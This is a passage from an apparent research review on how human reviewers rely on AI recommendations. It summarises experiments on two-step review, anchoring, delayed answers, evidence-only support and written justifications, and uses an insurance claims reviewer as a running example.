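The 47 additions are about 4% of all the findings the AI flagged, so the two-step group must have reported around 61% of flagged findings unaided and 65% after seeing the flags. The one-step group reported 71%. If the groups were equally skilled, the AI's flags raised the share reported by roughly ten percentage points when people saw them from the start, and by roughly four when people saw them after judging unaided.

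By the experiment's own standard, the two-step group should have revised more. The AI missed only about 16 of the 91 findings present. An average radiologist in the two-step group reported about 94 findings that the AI had not flagged, so at least 78 of those were false alarms. Yet the group's eight radiologists withdrew 18 findings in total. Answering first cannot fully explain the unflagged findings, because radiologists in the one-step group also reported about 82 each. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been defensible readings, since the experts often disagreed about the images.

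Fogliato and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lack of revision. Once a radiologist has finished an image, reconsidering it means interrupting her work to reopen a completed analysis. People also tend to defend decisions they have put effort into, and earlier research links reversing a decision to greater regret, even when the reversal improves the outcome. The experiment did not test these explanations. To isolate attachment to one's own answer, researchers could show some reviewers a stranger's first answer instead of their own and see whether they abandon it more readily.

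Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer are less influenced by that answer but more attached to their own. This can lead them to reject correct advice as well as wrong advice. If an organisation replaces its model with a much better one, reviewers who change their answer in only one of every twenty disagreements with the AI will gain little from the improvement.

The effect may be smaller where the stakes are higher. When a flagged finding called for immediate medical care, radiologists reported it 67% of the time in one-step review and 65% in two-step review. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers chose this comparison only after seeing their results, so it is more a reason to run another experiment than a basis for designing a review process.

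### Results with laypeople and physicians

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested several ways of presenting an algorithm's advice to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants predicted whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, or judged the risk of lending to loan applicants. According to Fogliato and colleagues, making participants record their own prediction first improved performance only marginally. They also report detecting neither anchoring nor any difference in performance in a similar experiment of their own in 2021.

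Another result from Green and Chen helps explain why the second step adds so little. In every condition, participants could not judge the accuracy of their own predictions or of the algorithm's, and they did not adjust their reliance on the algorithm to its performance. To revise well, a reviewer has to know which of two conflicting answers deserves more trust. Locking in her own answer first gives her something to compare with the AI's, but she still has to judge which one is right.

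In a trial with a chatbot, physicians revised their answers far more often than the radiologists did. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American physicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Twenty-seven saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave theirs first. In both groups, the system then showed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and critiqued each diagnosis.

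Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the case that lead to action, rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The written comparison may explain why they revised more than the radiologists, who saw only flags and confidence scores. The AI also performed well on its own, scoring just under 90%.

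Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% overall, not significantly better than the 82% of those who answered first. They did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points. This fits the idea that judging first lowers performance most when the AI is much better than the reviewer. But the difference could also have arisen because physicians in the answer-first group pasted their answers into the chatbot before it gave its own analysis. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the answer-first cases and 3% of the others. Everett and colleagues interpret this as the AI anchoring on the physician. An AI that has seen the reviewer's answer may repeat it, mistakes included, and the reviewer would then take the agreement as confirmation. The software should generate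 the AI's answer before it receives the reviewer's, or at least without giving the AI access to it.

### Anchoring under time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring among 28 pathology professionals, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. On half of the images, they had ten seconds to answer. Nobody reminded them of their first answers or asked them to revise, so the experiment shows how strongly an AI's estimate influences people's answers in one-step review, with each person's earlier estimate as the baseline.

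The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had ten seconds to answer. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the participant's earlier estimate had a weight of 0.57 and the AI's had a weight of 0.41 when there was no limit. With the limit, the weights were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

The researchers also counted harmful reversals, in which a participant who had been on the correct side of a threshold alone ended up on the wrong side along with the AI. They used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, which matters for genetic testing. Harmful reversals occurred in 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7%). In 29 others, a participant who had been on the wrong side alone ended up on the correct side along with the AI. Harmful reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, but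 the estimates involved were off by an average of 27.8 points with the limit and 19.4 without it.

These figures probably overstate anchoring. A pathologist who ignored the AI would still produce estimates similar to the AI's, because both are based on the same tissue, and some of that resemblance would appear in the model as the AI's influence. People also give somewhat different answers when they repeat a task after two weeks, so some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the advice. Time pressure makes estimates noisier, which could account for part of the shift in weights. Two-step review would give a cleaner measurement, since only moments separate the first answer from the second.

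### Summaries before or after the evidence

A reviewer who records her judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation can still be influenced by the AI if she has read an AI summary of the file. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters whether people read such a summary before or after the source material. For each of four Amazon products, 278 participants read the product description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each of the three. The researchers rewrote the judgments in the summaries to make some favourable and others unfavourable, so that the summary contradicted the reviews for half of the products.

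According to the published model, a summary shifted people's attitudes by about 0.9 points in its own direction when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. Both groups had already recorded a rating when they read the summary, so the difference must come from what they had read by then rather than from the act of recording.

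This experiment measured opinions, which have no correct answer, so it cannot show that people judged better when they read the reviews first. A summary ought to have less effect on someone who already knows the material. Still, the result suggests that a claims reviewer should see the documents before any AI summary, and certainly before she is asked for her own judgment.

Reviewers may not notice this influence. Participants ranked the AI summary as more helpful than the reviews in about 16% of cases, but it shifted their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28% of cases.

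### Placeholder answers, confidence and long tasks

Two-step review depends on the reviewer taking the first step seriously. A claims reviewer in a hurry can enter "pay" on every file, wait for the recommendation and then copy it. This takes only one extra click, and the system logs her first entry as an independent judgment even though she didn't make one.

Such placeholders are hard to identify. In the radiology experiment, the software preset every finding to "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three-quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were certain that a finding was absent or had not bothered to change the default. In the physicians' trial, six of the 43 people in the answer-first group departed from the instructions on at least one case, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Nobody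 in the other group did. When Everett and colleagues excluded those six, the answer-first group took significantly longer per case, at 723 seconds compared with 631, so the skipped steps had hidden some of the extra time that answering first required.

Removing the default would at least force an active choice. An organisation can also score the first answers separately from the final ones. If a reviewer's first answers are no more accurate than answering "pay" every time, but her final answers almost always match the model's, the first step isn't working.

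Some designs ask for confidence as well as an answer. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had participants make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale both before and after seeing AI advice. With yes-or-no decisions, confidence ratings can reveal influence that the answer alone would miss, such as when a reviewer keeps "refuse" but drops from very sure to unsure. Asking for confidence might also make revision easier, because someone who has called her first answer a guess has less to defend, but none of these experiments tested that. In the pathology data, participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates moved slightly less towards the AI's.

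Many outputs have no short answer to record. A reviewer can record "refuse" with one click, but if she must write her own version of a legal summary or a computer program before seeing the AI's, she does the whole job herself. In the personnel-policy experiment, writing first also led some people to merge their draft with the AI's into an answer that contradicted itself. A designer can instead ask the reviewer for only the part of her judgment that fits in a few words. Before opening a summary of a contract, for example, she could list the three clauses it must mention. She would then notice if one were missing, although the list would not help her spot a wrong date in a clause that the summary included.

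### Combining the two judgments by rule

If people revise poorly, an organisation can skip the revision step and use a fixed rule to combine the reviewer's and the AI's separate answers into a decision. For estimates, the rule can be an average. If the reviewer estimates $4,000 and the model estimates $6,000, the result is $5,000, or $5,600 if past cases justify giving the model's estimate a weight of 0.8. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. When two equally accurate estimators make independent errors, the typical error of their average is about 30% smaller than either one's alone.

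Tsuchiya and Baba cite earlier research in which averaging several opinions or taking a majority vote usually beat letting people choose among them. They attribute much of the difference to conformity, and in their own experiment participants relied too heavily on AI advisers that agreed with one another. These findings only indirectly support combining one reviewer's judgment with one AI's, which neither the radiology experiment nor the physicians' trial tested.

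For yes-or-no decisions, a rule for combining the reviewer's and the model's judgments needs more than their two answers. Suppose the model is right on 80% of claims and the reviewer on 75%. With only this information, the best rule is to side with the model whenever they disagree, which makes the reviewer redundant. The rule can do better if it also uses the reviewer's confidence. Suppose she is sure about half of the claims and right on 90% of those, and right on 60% of the rest. If the model is equally accurate on both halves, a rule that follows her when she is sure and the model when she is not will be right on 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 80% = 85% of claims, which is better than either alone.

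The gain disappears if her confidence does not track her accuracy, and Green and Chen's results give reason to doubt that it will. An organisation can check this on past claims because two-step review leaves a record of first answers. It can also apply the rule only where the record supports it and send other disagreements to a second reviewer.

A rule doesn't account for the reasons behind an answer. If the reviewer refuses a claim because she has found a forged invoice, a rule that sides with the model discards the fact that should decide the case. Rules are therefore better suited to large numbers of similar estimates, such as repair costs or cell percentages, than to decisions that can depend on a single document.

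## Delaying or withholding the AI's answer

Two-step review makes the reviewer record a judgment before she sees the AI's. A designer can instead change when the AI's answer appears, or how much of it appears, without asking her to record anything. For the claims reviewer, there are four ways to do this:

- Fixed delay: the claim file opens at once, and the model's recommendation appears beside it after 30 seconds.
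- Answer on request: the recommendation stays hidden until she clicks a button.
- Evidence without a recommendation: the software shows her the policy clause and the photographs that bear on the claim, but never recommends paying or refusing.
- Partial explanation: the software recommends refusing the claim and gives some of the reasoning, and she has to work out the rest.

### What a reviewer does while she waits

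The argument for delaying the AI's answer is that the reviewer will form a hypothesis while she waits. For example, she may start reading the file and lean towards paying the claim before the model recommends refusing it, which gives her a view to compare with the recommendation. She might also find it easier to change her mind than in two-step review, because she has no logged answer to contradict. Chen and Schmidt (2024) argue more generally in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* that deliberate delays can interrupt automatic behaviour, but they offer a conceptual model and no experiment.

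A reviewer may wait out the delay without reading the file. A 30-second delay that starts when the file opens does not slow a reviewer who reads for three minutes, but one who skips the reading spends 100 minutes waiting over 200 claims and may be no better prepared when each recommendation appears.

A delay could also change the reviewer's opinion of the AI without changing how she reasons about the claim. She may take a slow answer as a sign that the system worked hard, or that it struggled. If her opinion of the AI rises, she will probably accept more of its outputs, both right and wrong, which will reduce her underreliance but increase her overreliance. If her opinion falls, the reverse will happen. Either way, she won't get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

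### Whether delay improves accuracy

The best evidence that delaying an algorithm's advice can help people assess it comes from *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019), which varied how quickly an algorithm gave advice on simple visual recognition tasks. Park's 2020 master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction*, covers the same experiments and reports that participants followed good algorithms more and bad algorithms somewhat less when the response was slow. Both changes should make final judgments more accurate. A general rise or fall in trust cannot explain them, because it would have moved reliance on good and bad algorithms in the same direction. In interviews, participants often described using the wait to compare their own way of estimating with the algorithm's.

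However, this result concerns how well people judged an algorithm as a whole. The claims reviewer works with a single model and needs to notice the one recommendation in five that is wrong. If the delay helps her see that the model is usually right, she may follow it more on every claim, including the ones it gets wrong.

More time can also help after the AI's advice has appeared. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), an experiment on anchoring, gave participants between 10 and 25 seconds for each decision. They were more likely to move away from a wrong AI prediction when they had more time. Of 47 participants asked afterwards, 15 said they had frequently used all the time available, 24 said occasionally, and 8 said rarely or never.

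*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) measured how long people chose to spend before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Time spent beforehand did not predict whether they revised their estimates, but people who spent longer afterwards revised more often and by more. This is weak evidence against delaying the recommendation, because people chose their own timing and may have taken longer on harder cases. The time afterwards also includes the time it takes to move a slider to a new estimate.

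Experiments with language models have mostly measured what people think of slow answers. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people do three short tasks with help from GPT-4o. About half wrote something new, such as a slogan for a software product. The others gave advice, for example to a coworker who could not concentrate at home. The first word of each answer appeared 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the prompt, depending on the participant's group, and the rest then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

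In an experiment by Tan and colleagues, people who waited 2 seconds for the AI's answers rated their thoughtfulness at 5.76 out of 7, compared with 6.09 for those who waited 9 seconds and 6.11 for those who waited 20. The 9-second group also found the answers more useful than the 2-second group did (6.44 against 6.19). The same model wrote the answers for all three groups, so the longer wait probably made them seem more thoughtful. The length of the wait did not detectably change how much people trusted the answers, how many prompts they sent or how often they copied text. The researchers did not score the work that participants handed in, so the experiment cannot show whether waiting improved that work.

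Few participants seem to have used the wait to think. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 63 said it made little or no difference, and 43 took it as a sign that the AI was deliberating. Only five described using it productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan the next prompt. The tasks may explain much of this, because someone who has asked for a slogan has nothing to judge until it arrives. A claims reviewer could spend the wait examining the file.

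How an answer appears can affect people's judgment of it even more than these ratings suggest. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, analysed votes on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two unnamed chatbots and pick the better answer. When a model had already answered the same question, the site decided at random whether to generate a new answer, which appeared as the model wrote it, or to show the stored answer all at once. For 265 texts that appeared both ways, the same text won 57% of its votes (excluding ties) when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the text incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

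Chen and colleagues used delays caused by busy servers to study the effect of waiting longer for text that had already started to appear. They found no gain for the model, and ruled out one of more than about 1.4 percentage points for each doubling of the wait. Each doubling also made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. A reviewer who questions the AI about a doubtful output might therefore ask less if every reply is slow.

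Slow answers can also lower people's opinion of an AI. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and relied on them less. Their explanation is that people think prediction is easy for a machine, so they do not give it credit for visible effort.

The evidence that delay improves accuracy therefore comes mainly from the visual tasks of Park and colleagues and from the meal experiment, which pooled results from its 30-second wait with those from two other designs. To test whether people form hypotheses while they wait, researchers could impose the same delay on everyone but show the case to only some participants during it. If only those participants catch more errors, the benefit comes from thinking about the case.

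These results give designers a reason to be careful about how software presents a delay. A message that the AI is processing the case, like the one in the meal experiment, may lead a reviewer to credit the AI with more work, although the delay is meant to get her to work on the case herself. The message would also be false in many review queues, where the model produces its answer before anyone opens the case. Tan told Washington Square News (2026), New York University's student newspaper, that designers could make a model appear more powerful than it is just by slowing it down, which raises ethical questions. An instruction such as "read the file; the recommendation will appear in 30 seconds" avoids the problem.

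The delay should also apply only to the recommendation. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which adding half a second to every action in a data visualisation tool made people explore less of the data and notice less in it. The delay is meant to get claims reviewers to read the photographs and invoices, and slow-loading files would discourage them from doing so.

### Who asks for an answer on request

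Hiding the recommendation behind a button lets the reviewer decide when to see it. Ideally, she reads the file, forms a view and asks for the model's recommendation only if she is unsure. But a click takes far less effort than reading a file. On the cost-benefit account, a reviewer who expects to follow the recommendation anyway has no reason to wait, so she clicks as soon as the file opens and sees the recommendation before forming a view, as in one-step review.

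In the experiments on wrong chatbot answers, people asked for help much more often with the film questions than with the reasoning puzzles. The tasks differ in many ways, but one plausible reason is that people know when they cannot remember the colour of a football shirt, while a puzzle with a tempting wrong answer does not feel difficult. If so, people ask for help when a question feels hard, and may not ask when a question feels easy but they are likely to get it wrong.

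With this design, overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer asks to see multiplied by the share of those that she accepts. Suppose one reviewer asks to see the AI's recommendation on every claim and accepts 70% of the wrong ones. Her overreliance is 70%, the same as before the insurer added the button. A colleague who asks on 40% of claims and accepts half of the wrong recommendations she sees has an overreliance of 20%. Their average falls to 45%, although the first reviewer's overreliance has not changed.

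The second reviewer's low figure also overstates how well she is doing. When she doesn't ask for a recommendation, she can't accept a wrong one, but she can still make the same mistake herself, and she loses the model's help when it is right. If she is right on 75% of claims alone and 82% with the recommendation, deciding claims alone lowers her accuracy on them by seven percentage points on average. Asking selectively makes her more accurate than always seeing the recommendation only if she is good at choosing which claims to handle alone.

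People high in Need for Cognition may wait longer before they click, which would fit Buçinca and colleagues' tentative finding that cognitive forcing helps them more.

When reviewers can request the AI's answer, an organisation can use its software logs to check whether they read the file first, by recording how long each file was open before the request. A reviewer who typically asks after two seconds has not read the file. The designer could keep the request button inactive until she has opened the main documents. This would delay the answer for as long as she takes to open them, though it cannot ensure that she reads them.

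### Evidence without a recommendation

A stricter design than letting the reviewer click to see the AI's answer is to withhold the answer entirely. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with a nutrition quiz. Participants saw two meals and chose the one with more of a given nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Each question depended on a single fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each fact came up in three questions, one to measure what the participant already knew, one with some form of support, and one to test what the participant had learned.

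The comparison conditions had no AI. In one of them, participants found out after answering whether they were right. In the other, they also read a sentence stating the fact. Each of the three experiments compared these conditions with a different form of AI support:

| AI support | Participants | Better decisions than without AI | Participants learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 251 | Yes | No |
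| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 268 | Yes | No |
| Explanation only | 221, and 300 in a replication | Yes | Yes |

The explanation shown with the recommendation was identical to the one that people in the comparison condition read after answering. Earlier research had found that people learn from explanations like these, but participants seem to have learned little from them when a recommendation had already told them which meal to choose.

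Gajos and Mamykina expected people who answered before seeing the AI's input to learn too, but they did not. Like the radiologists who rarely revised their first answers, these participants may have given little thought to what they saw after choosing. Participants who saw only the explanation had to use it to reach an answer. This took only one short step, such as reading that avocados are fatty and picking the meal with avocado from the two on the screen, but it was evidently enough for them to remember the fact.

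The researchers compare this with an experiment on navigation aids. One version displayed people's position on a map, and another added arrows showing where to turn. The two groups found their way equally well, but the group without arrows learned more about the route.

Reviewers who learn from the cases they review can catch more of the AI's mistakes. A claims reviewer who has worked out from the policy wording why a slow leak is not covered can notice when the model gets this wrong on a later claim. A reviewer who confirms 200 recommendations a day without reading the reasons may be no better at catching such mistakes after a year. The nutrition experiments tested how well people learned one-sentence facts within a single session, so they don't show how much a reviewer would learn over months.

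They also provide little evidence about overreliance. In the experiment that showed recommendations and explanations together, the AI was always right, because the researchers were studying engagement rather than trust. Better evidence comes from the experiment on mental health emergencies, where a biased system swayed people's decisions only when it made a recommendation.

Withholding the recommendation doesn't remove the AI's influence, because the software still selects which facts to show. If it shows the claims reviewer three photographs that suggest a slow leak and leaves out the one of a burst pipe, it steers her towards refusing the claim. The summaries of product reviews described earlier influenced people's opinions in a similar way.

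### Miller's evaluative AI

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, has proposed a broader change in the same direction. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that decision support tools should give people evidence for and against their own hypotheses instead of recommendations to accept or reject. He calls this evaluative AI. For a claim about water damage, it might work like this:

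1. The reviewer reads the claim and suspects a slow leak, which the policy excludes.
2. She enters this hypothesis, and the software lists evidence for it, such as old stains in a photograph, and against it, such as a plumber's invoice for a burst pipe dated the day of the claim.
3. She enters "burst pipe" as an alternative and gets the evidence for and against that.
4. She compares the two and decides.

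Miller bases the design on research into how experts make decisions. They tend to arrive at a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence for and against each one. A recommendation can interrupt this process by fixing their attention on one option, and an explanation usually supports that option. If the explanation doesn't convince them, the tool gives them little other help.

Miller also questions whether designers should try to replace fast thinking with slow thinking, as some readings of the dual-process account suggest they should. Experts' intuition can beat systematic analysis, and he cites research on diagnosis in gastroenterology where it did. With evaluative AI, a reviewer can start from her intuition and then test it.

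Miller argues in part that people cannot over-rely on a recommendation if there isn't one. This is true by definition, so it doesn't show whether they decide better. Wrongly refusing a claim harms the customer equally whether the reviewer weighed the evidence herself or followed the model. The useful comparison is therefore final accuracy. If the insurer's model improved from 80% to 95% accuracy and the claims reviewer's overreliance and underreliance stayed the same, she would be right on about 92% of claims. Showing her only the evidence would be better only if it made her right more often than that.

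Gajos and Mamykina's explanation-only experiment, which came before Miller's paper, supports one part of the proposal. People made better decisions with useful information and no recommendation than with no help. But the experiment did not test the more distinctive part of evaluative AI, in which people enter hypotheses and ask for evidence against them. This can fail because a reviewer who never thinks of a burst pipe will not ask about one. Miller allows for this by letting the tool suggest a manageable set of options, though a short list can also steer the reviewer.

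At a talk, Miller described the two kinds of support as two friends who give advice in different ways. He reports that only three of more than 100 people preferred the friend who recommends an answer. The idea appealed to that audience, but this is weak evidence of what reviewers would choose with 150 claims left to review.

Miller considers the design most suitable for medium- or high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently, have time to explore and are accountable for. An insurer could use it for the few large or disputed claims that a senior reviewer handles each week, but a reviewer with 200 claims a day wouldn't have time to compare hypotheses on each one.

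### Partial explanations and the claim that harder is better

Some designers show the AI's recommendation but leave out part of the explanation, hoping that people will think harder if they have to fill in the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this idea. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network in which each link has a length. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. All participants received a suggested solution, which was sometimes wrong, with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none.

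Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high Need for Cognition benefited more from the explanations.

The result makes more sense if explanations protect people from wrong answers by making errors easy to see, rather than by requiring extra effort. An explanation of a wrong path contains a mistake, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a shorter link that the route ignores, and leaving out part of the explanation may hide that mistake. If extra effort were what protected people, the partial explanation should have worked best, because it left them the most to do while still giving them something to work with.

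A made-up example shows how much more checking a partial explanation would have to prompt to match a full one. Suppose an explanation has five steps, one of which is wrong, and anyone who checks the full explanation finds the mistake. A partial explanation shows three of the steps, chosen at random, so the mistake is visible 60% of the time. When the mistake is in a missing step, people who work out the missing steps themselves find it half of the time. Overall, they find it 60% + 0.5 × 40% = 80% of the time. If 40% of people check a full explanation, 50% would have to check a partial one for the mistake to be found equally often. In the cost-benefit inequality, leaving steps out lowers *d*, the chance that a check exposes an error, and raises *c*, the effort of checking, so people have less reason to check.

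Full explanations did well here, even though they had failed to reduce overreliance in most earlier experiments. The tasks probably explain the difference. Adding up the lengths of the links in a suggested path is much easier than finding the shortest path, just as following a highlighted route through a large maze is easier than solving it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a similar interpretation of earlier experiments in which explanations failed to help. In one, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, a task so easy to do alone that an explanation saved them no effort. When the researchers who ran that experiment used harder questions from an American law school admission test, the explanations may have been too complicated to follow. Explanations did help people detect errors in a different experiment, which used open-ended questions that took more work to answer alone.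 Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed these interpretations after the results were known, but the partial-explanation experiments fit them.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It compared two ways for a chatbot to support its claims about data. The chatbot either showed the code behind the analysis or gave a citation that opened a small window with the analysis steps and their results. People judged wrong claims to be less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation, and they tended to judge correct claims to be more accurate with citations than with no explanation. Code would in principle let a skilled reader check everything, but most people would find the window easier to use. The experiments asked people how accurate the claims seemed, which is close to, but not the same as, asking whether they would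 accept or reject them.

These findings are compatible with what Gajos and Mamykina found when they made people do more of the work. Gajos and Mamykina withheld the conclusion and left the supporting fact intact, while the partial explanations showed the conclusion with only some of its support. The experiments used different tasks, so they don't directly compare the two approaches. If the claims reviewer's software hides the word "refuse", she has to decide what the policy clause means for the claim. If it shows "refuse" and hides the clause, she has to find the clause before she can check the recommendation, and she may decide not to bother.

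## Requiring written reasons

A reviewer can have the recommendation, the explanation and the file in front of her and still approve an output without thinking about any of them. One response is to require her to write down her reasons when she accepts an output, when she rejects one, or in both cases. Writing takes effort, so requiring reasons for only one of these decisions makes the other easier.

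Requiring reasons only for rejections is tempting because it takes little time. The claims reviewer rejects 20 of the 200 recommendations she reviews each day. At two minutes per reason, explaining those rejections adds 40 minutes to her day, while explaining her 180 acceptances would add six hours. Rejections also look like the exceptions that need explaining, especially to a manager who has just paid for the model.

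### How a one-sided demand tilts the decision

Suppose the reviewer has read a file and puts the chance that the model is wrong at *p*. Getting the claim right rather than wrong is worth *B* to her, and writing a reason costs her *k* on the same scale. Compared with accepting, overturning gains her *B* if the model is wrong and loses her *B* if it is right. If only rejections need a reason, she does better by overturning when *pB* − (1 − *p*)*B* > *k*, which simplifies to

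*p* > ½ + *k*/(2*B*)

When no reason is required, the reviewer overturns the model whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If the effort of writing a reason is half of *B*, the value she places on a right decision, she needs to be 75% sure the model is wrong. If the effort equals or exceeds *B*, she never overturns it, even when she is certain. Since *B* may be close to zero for her, even a short text box can change her decisions.

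The demand also gives her less reason to look for errors. Catching one is now worth *B* − *k* to her instead of *B*, so under the cost-benefit inequality she checks the file only if (1 − *a*) × *d* × (*B* − *k*) > *c*.

If only acceptances need a reason, the threshold falls to ½ − *k*/(2*B*), and she starts to overturn outputs that she thinks are probably right. If acceptances and rejections both need a reason and take equal effort, the effort cancels out and the threshold returns to one half. But equal effort is hard to arrange, because a reviewer who accepts can paraphrase the AI's explanation, while one who rejects has to write her own argument. A text box under both buttons may therefore still favour acceptance.

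Requiring reasons only for rejections will therefore tend to increase overreliance, but it doesn't always reduce accuracy. Of the reviewer's 20 daily overrides, 12 correct the model and 8 replace a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Suppose the requirement leads her to drop nine of them. If four of the nine would have corrected the model and five would have been mistaken, her overreliance rises from 70% to 80%, but she gets 165 claims right instead of 164. If six would have corrected the model and three would have been mistaken, her overreliance rises to 85% and she gets only 161 right. In both cases, logged overrides fall from 20 to 11, and a manager could easily mistake that for an improvement in the model.

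### When having to explain improves thinking

The formula counts the burden of giving a reason but no benefit. Requiring a reason is also meant to improve the decision, in the hope that someone who expects to explain herself will think harder. Psychologists call the expectation of having to explain oneself accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on when accountability weakens a bias, leaves it unchanged or makes it worse, and concluded that only some kinds produce more careful thought. It works best when people learn before they form an opinion that they will have to explain themselves, and when they do not know what the audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and wants to know how people reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

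Each condition has a plausible mechanism. People who don't know what the audience wants have to anticipate objections from several directions, so they criticise their own reasoning in advance. If they do know, they can just say what the audience wants to hear. People who are asked for reasons after they have committed to a decision tend to defend it instead of reconsidering it.

Tetlock found in 1983 that accountable people were less prone to anchoring: they gave less weight to the information they saw first (recounted in Wilkins, 2019, *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*). This is relevant to one-step review, where the AI's recommendation is often among the first things the reviewer sees.

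A typical review screen fails most of these conditions. The box asking for a reason appears only after the claims reviewer clicks "overturn", so she writes a defence of a decision she has already made. She also has a good idea of what her audience wants, which is a short queue and few disagreements with the model. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla suggest that managers may weigh an algorithm's advice by how much they expect the people they answer to will value it. Similarly, a reviewer whose supervisor admires the model has a reason to agree with it regardless of the claim's merits.

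*Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt answerable to, rather than the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists other harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

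An insurer could meet more of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions by telling the reviewer at the start of the day that a senior colleague will ask her to explain some of her decisions, both acceptances and rejections. The colleague would ask which documents she read and what she concluded from them, without revealing whether he agreed with the model. This would take more of his time than a text box, but the reviewer would know to expect the questions before she opened the first file.

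### Accountability with automated aids

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested in 2000 whether accountability reduces automation bias. They used a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the task and an earlier experiment on 80 students. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The instructions warned them that the aid could be wrong and said the gauges and map were always right.

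The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and, for another six, gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted. The students using it followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and 23% of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, so overestimating it doesn't explain why they followed the wrong instructions. They still responded correctly to more events than the students without the aid (88.7 against 83.7).

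In the 2000 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance afterwards, and varied which part. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer unannounced events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Expecting to justify other parts of the task did not have this benefit. If that pattern holds in an office, a claims reviewer who has to justify her daily total will focus on how many claims she processes rather than on the accuracy of her decisions.

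A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers had made accountable.

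The result did not carry over to professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and it may only mean that careful pilots also describe themselves as accountable. Professional pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, so an interview with a researcher may have added little. A new text box might likewise add little for an experienced claims reviewer.

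Participants in all of these experiments expected to talk to a person, whereas most real reviewers write into a database. Wilkins came closest to removing the person by having 40 people share resources with an automated partner in a computer game, with no researcher exercising authority over them. He told half of them to expect an interview and the other half that he was not collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and scored differently, but he detected no difference in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. He also told the second group that nothing they did would count, so the prospect of explaining may not have caused the differences in sharing and scores. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long such effects last, which is important for reviewers who see the same prompt every day.

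### A field trial with doctors

The best evidence on lasting use comes from a trial of antibiotic prescribing that did not involve AI. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for colds and other respiratory infections that antibiotics cannot cure. *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the plan for the trial, starts from the idea that many doctors already know the guidelines, so teaching the guidelines again would achieve little.

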